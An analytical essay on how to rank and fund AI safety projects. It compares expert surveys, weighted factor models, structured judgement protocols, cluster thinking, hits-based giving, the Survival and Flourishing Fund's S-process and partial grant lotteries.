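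The result depends heavily on the assumed distribution of true risks. In the simulation, nearly all threats have a tiny chance of causing extinction, and a risk ten times as large is ten times as rare. An analyst who starts with this assumption will attribute almost any high estimate to error. Someone who has specific reasons to think AI differs from a threat picked at random wouldn't accept it, and titotal stresses that the inputs are highly uncertain. A funder can at least try several assumptions about the size of the errors and see whether the same projects stay near the top. Rechecking the leading projects with new data and different reviewers also helps, because errors in a project's favour make it more likely to rank highly.

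### The same curse in intuitive choices

The curse also affects people who choose projects by intuition. A researcher who considers 30 ideas and follows the most exciting one has picked the highest of 30 noisy impressions. Titotal argues that replacing a calculation with a gut feeling adds another source of error to the ranking, which would make the curse worse. That holds if the gut feeling is less accurate than the calculation, but nobody has shown which is more accurate in AI safety.

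Intuition can also provide useful scepticism. Smith and Winkler suggest that the curse may be one reason executives distrust their analysts' results, and describe their correction as "disciplined skepticism". A grantmaker who doubts that $35 can buy a year of research is doing roughly what the formula does.

It is hard to apply the same scepticism to a project that feels exceptional. People rarely keep track of how many ideas they passed over, or how excited they were about earlier ideas that failed, so they cannot tell how much to discount the feeling. A researcher who wrote down a rough forecast for each idea could compare it with the results and learn how much to discount the next forecast, at least when results arrive within a few months.

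## Ranking by expert scoring

Calculations like these need figures that people in AI safety often don't have. It is easier to ask experts to score each option on a few stated criteria, then combine the scores into a ranking.

### A survey of 105 research areas

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, produced the first ranking of this kind for a broad range of technical research. They worked with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Each respondent picked the broad categories that matched their expertise, then said on a five-point scale how far they agreed with two statements about each area:

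- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage).
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

The 53 people made 546 assessments, or about five for each of the 105 areas. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's average importance by its average tractability to get a "promise" score out of 25. They left out 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question. The table shows the top seven of the remaining 76, with the number of raters in brackets.

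| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
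| Testing models' hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Testing groups of AI agents | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |

Respondents considered some other areas important but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. Controlling access to AI systems had the largest gap, scoring 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Securing the supply chain scored 4.57 and 3.00. Protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) scored 4.50 and 3.25, and getting models to reveal what they know scored 4.25 and 3.25. O'Brien and colleagues recommended larger programmes lasting two to five years for AI-specific cybersecurity.

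One area, understanding how language models reason, is on both lists. It scored 5.00 for importance and 3.50 for tractability, which placed it 12th for promise and gave it one of the largest gaps between the two scores.

### How easily the order changes

All three people who rated the top area's importance gave it a 5, and its four tractability ratings add up to 17. The next table shows what would happen if one or two of these ratings were lower and every other area kept its score.

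| Change | Promise | Place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.25 | 1st |
| One importance rating is 4 instead of 5 | 19.83 | 3rd |
| One importance rating is 3 instead of 5 | 18.42 | 6th |
| One tractability rating is a point lower | 20.00 | 3rd |
| One rating of each kind is a point lower | 18.67 | 5th |

Six of the top ten areas had only three or four importance ratings. Scores with more raters are steadier. Sixteen people rated the search for hidden abilities, so if one of them lowered their importance rating by a point, the area's score would fall by only 0.27. Even that would drop the area one place, because the scores are so close together.

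A rough calculation suggests that the order of the top five areas could be due to chance. The people who rated the monitoring of AI agents agreed unusually closely, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 on each question. If four people rate an area and agree that closely, a promise score of about 19 has a standard error of roughly 2.2, which is about the same as the gap between first place and fifth.

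*Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens, 2016) tested how many scorers are needed for a stable ranking by drawing samples of 15 to 90 people from a pool of 91. A later exercise, *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, used 42 experts and cites evidence that experts' collective opinion converges considerably when there are 40 or more of them. No area in the AI survey had more than 16 raters.

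Larger panels are possible in AI too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts in 37 countries, who rated 24 risks rather than projects. Their ratings could help a funder judge how important a problem is, but they don't show which project would do the most to address it.

The broad pattern in the 2025 survey is more believable than the exact order. Tests of dangerous abilities scored about 19 or 20, while four areas of deep learning theory scored between 5 and 9. But each of those four areas had only three raters, quite possibly the same three people.

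### Who rated what

O'Brien and colleagues encouraged people to rate only areas they knew. This kept out uninformed guesses, but different groups therefore scored different areas. If two areas both deserve 4.0 on each question, both should get a promise score of 16. But if one area's raters are half a point more generous on both questions, that area will score 20.25, which in this survey would have moved it from 19th place to second.

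People may also overrate their own field, since they chose to work in it and could benefit from new funding. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly by inviting people who had written key papers in each area, so some respondents probably rated their own line of research. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can measure the effect. At least a few respondents were willing to be harsh, since the three who rated research on double descent, a puzzle in learning theory, gave it an average of only 2.00 for importance.

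Of the 53 respondents, 52 found at least one area both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues consider this a strong signal for funders, but it is weaker than it looks because most people would probably say the same about their chosen field. A future survey could show which groups tend to give high scores by asking everyone to rate a few of the same areas.

Low participation also removed whole subjects from the ranking. Every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy had too few ratings to be ranked, including auditing and ways to prevent AI from concentrating power. Tests of whether AI can automate AI research also had too few, although similar tests of other abilities came second, third and fifth. A funder who looked only at the ranking might think that experts had judged these areas unpromising, when very few had rated them.

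### What the questions measured

The tractability question favours work that produces measurable results within two years for about $10 million. A team can build a new test of hacking ability in that time, but secure hardware for a data centre may take much longer and cost far more. O'Brien and colleagues chose these limits to make the results useful to funders making decisions soon, and they acknowledge that the limits disadvantage long-term research. A government with $500 million to spend over ten years might get a very different ranking from the same experts.

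The importance question has a low threshold for severe harm, which both an accident that kills 101 people and the end of civilisation would pass. Someone who cares mainly about human extinction could therefore reject the ranking without disagreeing with any of the answers.

A scale of agreement also hides large differences in value, so these scores can't show whether the value of research is heavy-tailed. Respondents could strongly agree that two areas would significantly reduce risk, even if they thought one would reduce it ten times as much as the other. The highest promise score is only about four and a half times the lowest.

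The survey also had no question about neglectedness, so an area that already receives $200 million could get the same score as one that receives $5 million. Respondents may have allowed for this, since the tractability question was about *additional* money, but to do so they would have needed to know what others were spending.

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that research on dangerous capabilities is underfunded relative to its importance, though they say that AI companies, non-profits and government institutes already work on it. The ratings can't show whether this existing work is enough. More direct evidence of underfunding comes from five of the 31 respondents who favoured such research, who said that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent.

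### A workshop on AI security

The 2026 agenda by Gekker and colleagues took both neglectedness and large differences in value into account. It covers policy as well as technical projects, but only within AI security. Researchers from Irregular, an AI security company, and RAND, a research organisation, ran the process in four steps:

1. They invited 30 senior experts to interviews, spoke to five, and drew up a list of 60 possible projects.
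2. Fourteen people attended a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They suggested more projects, rated each one's importance from 1 to 5 on their own, and then discussed their reasons.
3. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take.
4. Two researchers searched for existing efforts that were large enough to make substantial progress on each project.

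Gekker and colleagues then converted the importance ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to reflect how the scoring guide had described them. One rating of 5 therefore counts as much as ten ratings of 4. They calculated cost-effectiveness as

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

If three teams are already working on a project, the formula divides its value by four, as though a new team would contribute an equal share. This is a simple way to account for neglectedness, but it counts a large programme the same as a much smaller one. It also misses confidential work, which is probably common in security.

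The two scores give very different lists.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| A US strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Frameworks for controlling what AI agents can access | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing (hardware that protects data and models while in use) | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies | 36.83 | 1.74 |
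| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming (simulated attacks that look for weaknesses) | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| A public hub for security guidance and training materials | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The hub ranks first for cost-effectiveness, although it has the lowest importance score of the 20 projects with published scores. The highest importance score is about five times the lowest, but the divisor in Gekker and colleagues' cost-effectiveness calculation varies several hundredfold, so cost-effectiveness depends mostly on the divisor. They say the count of existing efforts influenced the results least, so the order must have depended largely on the estimates of effort, which seven people made in sessions of about an hour.

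Both lists can be useful. A small team could build the hub but couldn't write national policy, while a large funder could pay for the hub and still have nearly all its budget left for harder projects. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that many of the most important projects are among the hardest to carry out.

Only one project, auditing AI companies, was in the top ten on both measures in the published scores. It came second on cost-effectiveness, but the agenda lists it only among the most important projects. Gekker and colleagues also merged three projects on sharing information into one. The three had separate cost-effectiveness scores of 0.59, 0.14 and 0.08, so a project's rank can depend a lot on how broadly someone defines it.

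### How the conversion affected the order

The published averages are precise enough to work out how people rated the deterrence strategy and confidential computing.

| | Ratings of 5 | Ratings of 4 | Ratings of 3 | Ratings of 2 | Ordinary average | Converted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence strategy | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4.0 | 46.9 |
| Confidential computing | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 4.4 | 42.7 |

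On the ordinary scale, confidential computing scores higher because everyone gave it at least a 4. The conversion puts the deterrence strategy ahead because a larger share of its raters gave it a 5, and lower ratings hardly affect the converted average. This makes sense if a 5 means ten times as much value as a 4. But if one person had given the deterrence strategy a 4 instead of a 5, its converted average would have fallen to 36.9, dropping it from first place to seventh.

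Irregular, whose staff helped design the method, also had a financial interest in some of the results because it sells red-teaming and auditing services. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for signs of bias. The experts themselves rated auditing and red-teaming highly, but half the workshop participants came from industry, and the paper doesn't name their employers.

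### Where the two exercises overlap

Three security topics appear in both exercises, although the descriptions don't match exactly.

| Topic | 2025 importance | 2025 tractability | 2025 place (of 76) | 2026 importance | 2026 cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23rd | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Protecting model weights | 4.50 | 3.25 | 31st | 35.54 | 0.03 |
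| Stopping models from copying themselves to outside computers | 4.00 | 2.75 | 58th | 35.20 | 0.03 |

Both groups considered all three projects important but difficult. In 2026, all three ranked in the top ten for importance and among the four least cost-effective projects with published scores. The two exercises used different questions and formulas, so this agreement is better evidence than any one project's rank in either exercise. But some people may have taken part in both, and security experts may share blind spots.

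The comparison is less clear for AI agents. The 2025 respondents thought $10 million would do a lot to improve monitoring, while the 2026 experts gave frameworks for controlling agents' access a cost-effectiveness of only 0.03. These are different tasks, and a monitoring tool is probably easier to build than a framework that many companies would have to adopt. The two groups may not disagree, although they would appear to if a funder treated both tasks as "agent safety".

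### Weighted factor models

Both exercises multiplied or divided their scores. A weighted factor model instead adds the scores, after multiplying each by a weight that reflects how much the criterion matters. In this invented example, a funder scores two projects from 0 to 10 on three criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Test for deception | Incident-sharing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact if it works | 3 | 7 | 6 |
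| Feasibility | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Neglectedness | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | | 40 | 35 |
| Total if neglectedness has a weight of 2 | | 43 | 44 |

The test ranks first with the original weights, but the incident-sharing system overtakes it if the weight on neglectedness rises from 1 to more than about 1.8. A funder who is confident that the right weight is close to 1 can ignore this, but one who chose the weight without much thought should treat the projects as roughly equal.

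Adding scores can also hide a fatal weakness. A project with 10 for impact, 10 for neglectedness and 0 for feasibility would score 40 with the original weights, as much as the test for deception, even though it can't work. Multiplying the scores would give it zero. Users can also avoid the problem by first removing any project that fails a minimum standard.

### Screening 300 ideas in 100 hours

In 2023, a team at Rethink Priorities used a weighted factor model to look for new organisations that could reduce existential risk, especially from AI. They collected about 300 ideas, roughly 80% of them from people outside the team. Three researchers scored the ideas, spending about two minutes on each, and one or two specialists in each field commented on the leading ones. A researcher then spent around half an hour on each of the top 30, and a colleague checked the reasoning. The whole process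 took about 100 hours.

The team published 20 ideas and picked out five as especially promising, including better security at AI companies and training for people who want to work on AI policy. They estimated a 40% chance that they would drop any given idea after another five to ten hours of research. If those chances were independent, the chance that all five favourites would survive was only about 8%. But the team would need only 25 to 50 hours to check all five, which is little time to spend before starting an organisation.

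The score for potential impact was the model's most important input and also its weakest. The team told a reader that this score was "basically just a guess" about what would happen if someone carried out the project extremely well. Two minutes is too little time to improve such a guess much.

In *Incubating AI x-risk projects*, a December 2023 retrospective, Snodin wrote that the weighted factor model "wasn't the best choice" and that it might have been better to focus on understanding the views of central people in the field. He had led the team for over half a year, but stressed that he held these views with fairly low confidence.

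When a reader asked for his reasons, he recalled that the model's results hadn't seemed very different from the team's first intuitions. The researchers had also known little about each project when they scored it. He thought central experts' much greater knowledge of the field outweighed the risk of bias and groupthink.

The model and the intuitions came from the same team, so their agreement is unsurprising and doesn't show that either was right. It does suggest that two minutes of structured scoring added little and that the team needed more information about the projects. For example, they were surprised at least once to find many others already working in an area that had looked neglected. Well-connected experts could probably have told them this in one conversation. But those experts may not have known which project would reduce risk most, because they rarely get feedback on that either.

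### Choosing an organisation to found

Alexandra Bos used a similar process to decide what kind of organisation to start. She collected about 85 ideas and spent a few minutes scoring each in a weighted factor model, with criteria that could include her motivation and fit. Four people who knew both her and the field checked her top 30. She then spent four to six hours researching each of the top ten, discussed them with experts, and spent another 15 to 20 hours on each of the top three. She chose to found Catalyze Impact, which helps people start AI safety organisations.

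These steps add up to around 100 hours, about the same as Rethink Priorities spent on 300 ideas. Bos spent roughly half of that time on just three options, looking for evidence and for reasons each might fail. She left impact out of her more detailed scoring because she didn't think she could quantify it accurately, and discussed it in written reports instead. She used the model to narrow the list, but the final choice depended on the reports and her own judgement.

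Bos argues that people who search widely will usually find something better than their first idea. That seems likely if they can tell which ideas are better, but she doesn't say where her own first favourite ended up.

### Whether the rankings changed what people did

There is little sign that the two large exercises redirected any money. IAPS's *Expert Survey*, the institute's summary of the 2025 results, says the rankings "may support" decisions about resources but mentions no grant that followed. Irregular's announcement of the 2026 agenda expresses only a hope that it will help people act. The agenda came out in July 2026, so funders have had little time to respond.

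An increase in funding for a highly ranked area wouldn't prove that the ranking caused it. Before O'Brien and colleagues published their results, Open Philanthropy had already asked for proposals on whether models can hide dangerous behaviour, as part of a $40 million programme. The experts and the funder may have reached the same view independently.

Funding is also hard to trace. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) draws on a consultation with researchers and funders in ten countries. It reports that "no shared map exists" of funding where AI security and cybersecurity meet, and that almost none of the philanthropic money for AI safety reaches this work. Tests of models' hacking ability had ranked fifth in the survey a year earlier. Government institutes run such tests, but a high ranking evidently hadn't been enough to attract much philanthropic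 money. One researcher consulted said that people already broadly knew what to study but lacked the shared infrastructure to do it well.

The clearest effects come from the two smaller exercises, where the people doing the ranking could act on it themselves. Snodin reports that his team seriously considered 19 of the 300 ideas and looked for founders for four. By December 2023 it was running one project itself, on AI advocacy, and was about to launch another to prepare students for careers in US policy. After that, the team no longer looked for outside founders by default, mainly because money was tight, suitable founders were scarce and AI projects were hard for generalists to start. The team had scored the ideas without knowing who would carry them out.

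Bos's choice also led to a working organisation, Catalyze Impact, which ran its first incubation programme in London in the winter of 2024–25. Eleven new organisations took part, and some soon received funding. Nobody knows whether her first idea would have done more good.

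## Combining intuition with explicit ranking

Many of the numbers in these rankings began as guesses. The fourth premise of the case for intuition, that explicit ranking adds too little to justify the effort, looks strongest when ranking only turns guesses into numbers. But a structured process can also change the guesses, or what people do with them.

### What structure can add to a guess

Breaking a judgement into parts makes it more accurate only if people can guess the parts much better than the whole. Suppose a reviewer's direct guesses about a project's value are typically wrong by a factor of ten. The reviewer could instead guess the size of the risk, the chance that the method works and the chance that companies adopt it, then multiply the three. If the errors are independent and similar in size, the product is more accurate than the direct guess only when each part is typically wrong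 by less than a factor of about 3.8 (10^(1/√3)). If the guesses for even one part are typically wrong by a factor of ten, splitting up the judgement doesn't improve accuracy.

It can still show people which part to check, such as whether companies would adopt the method.

Averaging several people's scores works best if they score the projects before hearing one another's views. In *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022) warn against relying on a single expert and against forcing a group to agree. One alternative they describe is the Delphi technique, in which experts estimate anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. They also warn against confusing facts with values, as both sides did in Denver's dispute over which bullets its police should use.

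Written reasons let colleagues find mistakes only if the reasons came before the conclusion. Kahneman told Duke, in *Deciding, Fast and Slow with Daniel Kahneman*, that people often reach a belief first and then invent reasons that all support it. If a grantmaker fills in the scoring form after deciding to fund a project, the form gives colleagues little help in finding mistakes.

Records help a funder learn, at least about results it can observe. Kahneman preferred to ask people to rate how promising an investment is from one to seven, because they find probabilities hard to judge. But a forecast that two companies have a 70% chance of adopting a method within a year is easier to check than a rating of five out of seven, so it may be more useful. A funder could ask for both a rating and a forecast.

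### Kahneman's army interviews

The best-known case for combining structure with intuition comes from the Israeli army in the mid-1950s. The army asked Kahneman, then a lieutenant with a bachelor's degree in psychology and mathematics, to design an interview for combat recruits. Until then, interviewers had given each recruit a single score based on their impression, and these scores predicted performance badly.

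Kahneman had just read Meehl's book comparing experts with formulas. He chose six traits: sense of duty, sociability, energy, punctuality, independent thought and what people then called "masculine pride". Interviewers had to ask factual questions about one trait and score it before moving on to the next. They hated this, and one told him, "You are turning us into robots." As a compromise, Kahneman let them close their eyes after the six ratings and judge how good a soldier the recruit would be.

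A few months later, the army could compare the scores with performance data. The table combines the account Kahneman gave Duke with the one in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, which he wrote with Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony for MIT Sloan Management Review.

| Judgement | How well it predicted performance |
|---|---|
| Overall impression from the old interview | Poorly |
| Average of the six trait scores | Better |
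| Overall impression after scoring the traits | About as well as the average |
| The average and the later impression combined | Best |

The improvement was real but limited. *Effective Interviewing* (2024), a summary of the episode, describes the interview as going from useless to "moderately useful".

The last row shows that the interviewers' intuition captured something the six scores missed. Averaging the two judgements helps more when they are less correlated. If each has an accuracy of 0.3 and the correlation between them is 0.5, their average has an accuracy of about 0.35. If the correlation is 0.9, the accuracy is only 0.31.

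The order of the steps probably mattered too. In an unstructured interview, people tend to form an impression quickly and spend the remaining time justifying it. Kahneman's interviewers collected many separate facts before they were allowed an overall opinion.

The army learned that the closed-eyes rating deserved a place in the final score because it could find out within months which recruits did well. An AI safety grant panel could copy the order of the ratings, but it would have no similar way to find out how much weight its reviewers' overall impressions deserve.

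Recording the parts first also doesn't guarantee a good final judgement. The doctors who rated biopsies for Hodgkin's disease first recorded the relevant features, but their overall ratings were still almost useless.

### The Mediating Assessments Protocol

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony turned the interview into a general procedure for large decisions, the Mediating Assessments Protocol. A mediating assessment is a rating of one aspect of an option, which people make before judging the option as a whole. The Uncertainty Project's *The Mediating Assessments Protocol* lists six steps, starting with choosing the assessments and ending with a final judgement, which participants should "delay" but not "ban".

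As an invented example, suppose a team asks for $2 million to build a system for sharing security incident reports.

Before studying the proposal, staff choose five questions to assess. They first check whether any company will share its reports, because the project can't work if none will. They find that three of five companies have agreed in writing.

Funders can have a different person assess each aspect of a proposal, without seeing the other ratings, so that an impressive team can't make the plan look safer than it is. Each person compares the proposal with 40 earlier grants on that aspect and gives it a percentile, because judging that a team resembles the ten best is easier than deciding what "strong" means.

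A panel can review a project one aspect at a time. Three members each write down a rating, discuss it and then rate again. For safety from misuse, they first write 60, 55 and 15. The third member has seen attackers use stolen security reports and explains how. They then rate it 25, 20 and 15, and the panel records the median, 20.

**Judge the whole.** Only when all five ratings are on the table do members say whether they would fund the project.

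| Aspect | Main evidence | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' willingness | Three of five have agreed in writing | 70 |
| Usefulness of the reports | Similar systems changed practice in two other industries | 65 |
| Team | Has run a secure database but never negotiated with rival firms | 45 |
| Addition to existing work | Nobody runs such a system | 85 |
| Safety from misuse | Attackers could steal details of unfixed weaknesses | 20 |

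The average score is 57, slightly above that of a typical past grant, so a panel that ranked by averages might fund the project as it stands. This panel instead offers $300,000 for a first version that covers only weaknesses companies have already fixed. That removes most of the danger, and the panel would not have found this option by using any formula to combine the five scores.

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise against giving the assessments explicit weights. They say executives reject weights because weights make decisions mechanical and leave no room for intuition, including intuition about how the criteria interact. The incident-sharing example supports the point about interactions, but executives' dislike of a method is not evidence that it is less accurate. A cautious panel could also calculate the simple average of the assessments and ask members to explain any large departure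 from it.

There is little evidence for the protocol itself. Dozens of studies have found that structured interviews predict job performance better than unstructured ones, but choosing a strategy is a different task. A venture capital firm that adopted the protocol told its designers that the protocol saved time and led to distinctly better decisions on several investments. However, MIT Sloan Management Review acknowledges that the quantitative effects will take years to assess.

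### Limiting the weight of one argument

A panel also has to decide what to do when one estimate is enormous. Karnofsky described two approaches in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, someone makes a best guess for each step of a single model and accepts the result. In cluster thinking, they consider what several perspectives recommend and limit the influence of any that is very uncertain.

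His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might help people to settle in space. The sequence thinker calculates the lives saved per dollar by each and then discounts both. The vaccination estimate falls by 50% twice, to a quarter of its original size. The space estimate falls by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, to 1/8,000 of its original size. Even after these steep discounts, the space charity wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high, which is easy to reach when the calculation includes everyone who might ever live in space.

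A cluster thinker counts the space estimate as one point in that charity's favour, but prefers the vaccination charity because it has a more reliable estimate, a better organisation and more expert support, and because charities of its type have a better track record. If an argument is uncertain enough, a cluster thinker gives a claim that one option is 100,000 times better no more weight than a claim that it is ten times better.

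Karnofsky favours cluster thinking mainly because one missing or badly estimated step can ruin a long calculation. He also points out that successful forecasting systems usually combine several models and don't let one extreme result dominate. Cluster thinking has an effect similar to the correction for the optimizer's curse, which shrinks estimates with large errors. That correction requires a figure for the size of the errors, whereas cluster thinking leaves the weights to judgement.

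This makes cluster thinking hard to argue with. Karnofsky admits that he sometimes tells people he sees no problem with their reasoning but isn't giving it much weight. He suggests they make the argument less uncertain, for instance by showing that a different line of reasoning leads to the same answer.

Cluster thinking can also reject an unusual idea that is right. Karnofsky wrote that he initially resisted other people's views on which global catastrophic risks were most worrying, because they seemed to rest on naive chains of logic. He later decided that the views were better researched than he had realised. Someone who strictly limited the weight of such arguments early on might never have funded AI safety.

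He therefore uses sequence thinking to generate and examine ideas, and cluster thinking to make most final choices. He thought GiveWell's calculations had probably helped more by prompting its staff to clarify and debate their views than by identifying the most cost-effective charities. On that view, a calculation with poor inputs can be worth doing even if nobody follows its ranking.

### Backing one person's judgement

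Some good projects look bad to most reviewers. In its 2016 essay on "hits-based giving", Open Philanthropy said it was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail, if the expected value was high enough. It suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of philanthropy's impact. At an event recorded by Open Philanthropy (2017), Karnofsky compared this approach to venture capital, in which a funder makes ten big bets, nine fail "miserably and even comically", and the tenth pays for them all.

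Such a funder can't wait for everyone to agree. Suppose five staff members score two proposals. All five give the first proposal 5 points, while the second gets 20 from one person and 0 from the others, for an average of 4. A panel that goes by averages will choose the first. But if the enthusiast has spent years on the subject and the others have spent an hour, the second could easily be the better bet. Karnofsky (2016), in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, wrote that Open Philanthropy had designed its process to put major weight on the views of individual leaders and programme officers.

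Coefficient Giving, as the funder is now called, still relies heavily on individuals, since a typical grant needs only one approval besides the investigator's. But a proposal has to compare well with other uses of the money as well as interest the investigator. Outsiders can't check most of that comparison.

The approach depends on whether the bets are as likely to succeed as staff think. If one grant in ten succeeds and each success is worth 20 ordinary grants, the programme does twice as much good as ordinary grantmaking. If only one in 50 succeeds, it does 0.4 times as much. A funder can't quickly tell which is true. Ten failures in a row would happen 35% of the time at the higher success rate and 82% at the lower one. For 50 failures in a row, the figures are 0.5% and 36%, which is much better evidence, but only if the funder can recognise a success.

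*How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a response to the essay *Hits-based giving*, proposed a study to count the approach's successes and offered $1,500 for carrying it out. In AI safety, such a study could count methods that companies adopted, but not catastrophes that grants prevented.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund combines individual judgement with an algorithm in its S-process (S stands for simulation). The funders choose four to twelve "recommenders" to evaluate applications. For each application, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, depending on how much money the applicant already has. Most curves start high and fall to zero where more money would be useless.

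The algorithm then lets the recommenders take turns allocating money, each according to their own curves (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). They discuss the result, voting on which topics to discuss first, and can change their curves until the end of the last meeting. The funders also draw curves, which show how much they value letting each recommender allocate more money, and can adjust the final amounts.

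In this invented example, Ana and Ben have $600,000 to allocate in steps of $100,000. The table shows how much good they think each applicant's first, second and third $100,000 would do.

| Applicant | Ana's values | Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
| Test for deception | 10, 8, 6 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Incident-sharing system | 3, 2, 0 | 10, 9, 8 |
| Fellowship | 7, 5, 3 | 6, 5, 4 |

Ana gives the first $100,000 to the test (10), and Ben gives the second to the sharing system (10). They do the same again (8 and 9). For Ana, a third step for the test is worth 6 and a first step for the fellowship 7, so she funds the fellowship. Ben gives the last $100,000 to the sharing system (8). The test ends up with $200,000, the sharing system with $300,000 and the fellowship with $100,000.

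Averaging their values first would give each applicant $200,000. The fellowship would gain because both people like it fairly well, though it is neither person's favourite. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says its system is designed to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone is excited about.

Discussion can change the allocation a lot. If Ana tells Ben that the largest AI companies have refused to share reports, he might lower his values for the sharing system to 3, 2 and 1. The test and the fellowship would then get $300,000 each, and the sharing system would get nothing. Because Ben's curves are explicit, he can see exactly how his new values change the allocation.

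Real recommenders disagree about as sharply as Ana and Ben. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommendations by twelve people in three groups. For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, one group recommended $1,561,000, another $46,000 and the third nothing. The fund also simulated a recommender that used the average of everyone's curves, which accounted for $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total.

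The process has some weaknesses. Ana could understate her interest in the fellowship in the hope that Ben will pay for it. An algorithm that always buys the most valuable next step may also neglect an organisation that needs $300,000 before it can do anything, because the first $100,000 achieves nothing. To avoid this, recommenders would have to treat the $300,000 as a single step.

Relying on enthusiasts is more dangerous when projects can do harm. If twelve recommenders each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for an excellent one, there is a 72% chance that at least one will. The fund lets recommenders publicly disown a recommendation, but this doesn't block it. The 2025 list includes a $667,000 recommendation for one company, although at least two recommenders had disowned it.

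Nobody has shown that the S-process chooses better projects than a good committee would. Its clearest advantage is that the curves measure marginal value directly, so recommenders can stop adding money when it would do more good elsewhere. The fund can also use the curves to see what it would do with a larger budget. After the 2025 round, the fund published further funding recommendations for other donors.

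### Partial lotteries

If reviewers can recognise weak proposals but can't rank the good ones, a funder can use a partial lottery. Reviewers reject the weak proposals and sometimes choose a few outstanding ones to fund outright, and the funder draws the other winners at random from the rest. AISI's Alignment Project funded 60 of its 101 shortlisted proposals. It could instead have funded the best 40, rejected the worst 20 and drawn 20 from the 41 in between.

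The loss in value depends on how informative the scores are about the proposals in the draw. The table uses the earlier selection model, with 100 projects and money for ten. It shows the average value of a funded project relative to one picked at random from all 100.

| Spread of values and accuracy of scores | Fund the top 10 | Draw 10 from the top 20 | Draw 10 from the top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
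| Wide spread, accuracy 0.6 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Wide spread, accuracy 0.3 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Narrow spread, accuracy 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

When scores are accurate and values vary widely, a lottery among the top 30 loses almost half the benefit. But the model assumes that scores are as informative among good proposals as among bad ones, and the NeurIPS results suggest that they may not be. If scores don't predict which of the top 30 are better, choosing among them by lottery loses nothing and saves the time reviewers would have spent arguing about their order.

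A lottery also produces better evidence than ordinary selection. In the AISI example, the 20 winners and 21 losers of the draw would differ only by chance. A year later, AISI could compare what the two groups had published and whether companies had used it. It could also count how many losing teams had done the work anyway with other money, which would show how much difference the grants made. With about 20 teams in each group, only large differences would be visible, but the evidence would build up over several rounds.

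New Zealand's Health Research Council began using a lottery in the 2010s for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional health research. In a survey of applicants that Liu and colleagues published in 2020, 63% of the 126 respondents found the lottery acceptable for these grants and 25% did not. For other kinds of grant, 40% found it acceptable and 37% did not. Most respondents said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications. These results suggest that researchers will tolerate a lottery for risky work, but they aren't evidence that it leads to better research.

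### Matching the method to the decision

A thorough process makes sense only for a large enough decision. If a panel spends 40 hours on the Mediating Assessments Protocol at $100 an hour, the process costs $4,000. That is more than half of BlueDot's average grant of about $7,200, but only 0.0025% of the $160 million that Coefficient Giving approved for Resolution.

| Decision | Suitable method |
|---|---|
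| Small grants that are easy to stop | One informed person decides and records a forecast |
| Many similar proposals, with little to separate the good ones | Screening, then a partial lottery |
| Dozens of organisations that could each use more or less money | S-process |
| A few large or irreversible choices | Mediating Assessments Protocol |
| A speculative idea that one expert understands well | Hits-based giving, with a separate check for possible harm |
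| A choice that depends on one huge, uncertain estimate | Cluster thinking |

Whether a project's effects can be undone sometimes matters more than the project's size. A funder can stop paying for a disappointing experiment after three months, but it can't recall a published method for making AI models more dangerous, or easily undo a bad law. A lottery or one person's enthusiasm is therefore a poor basis for approving projects that risk lasting harm, even cheap ones.

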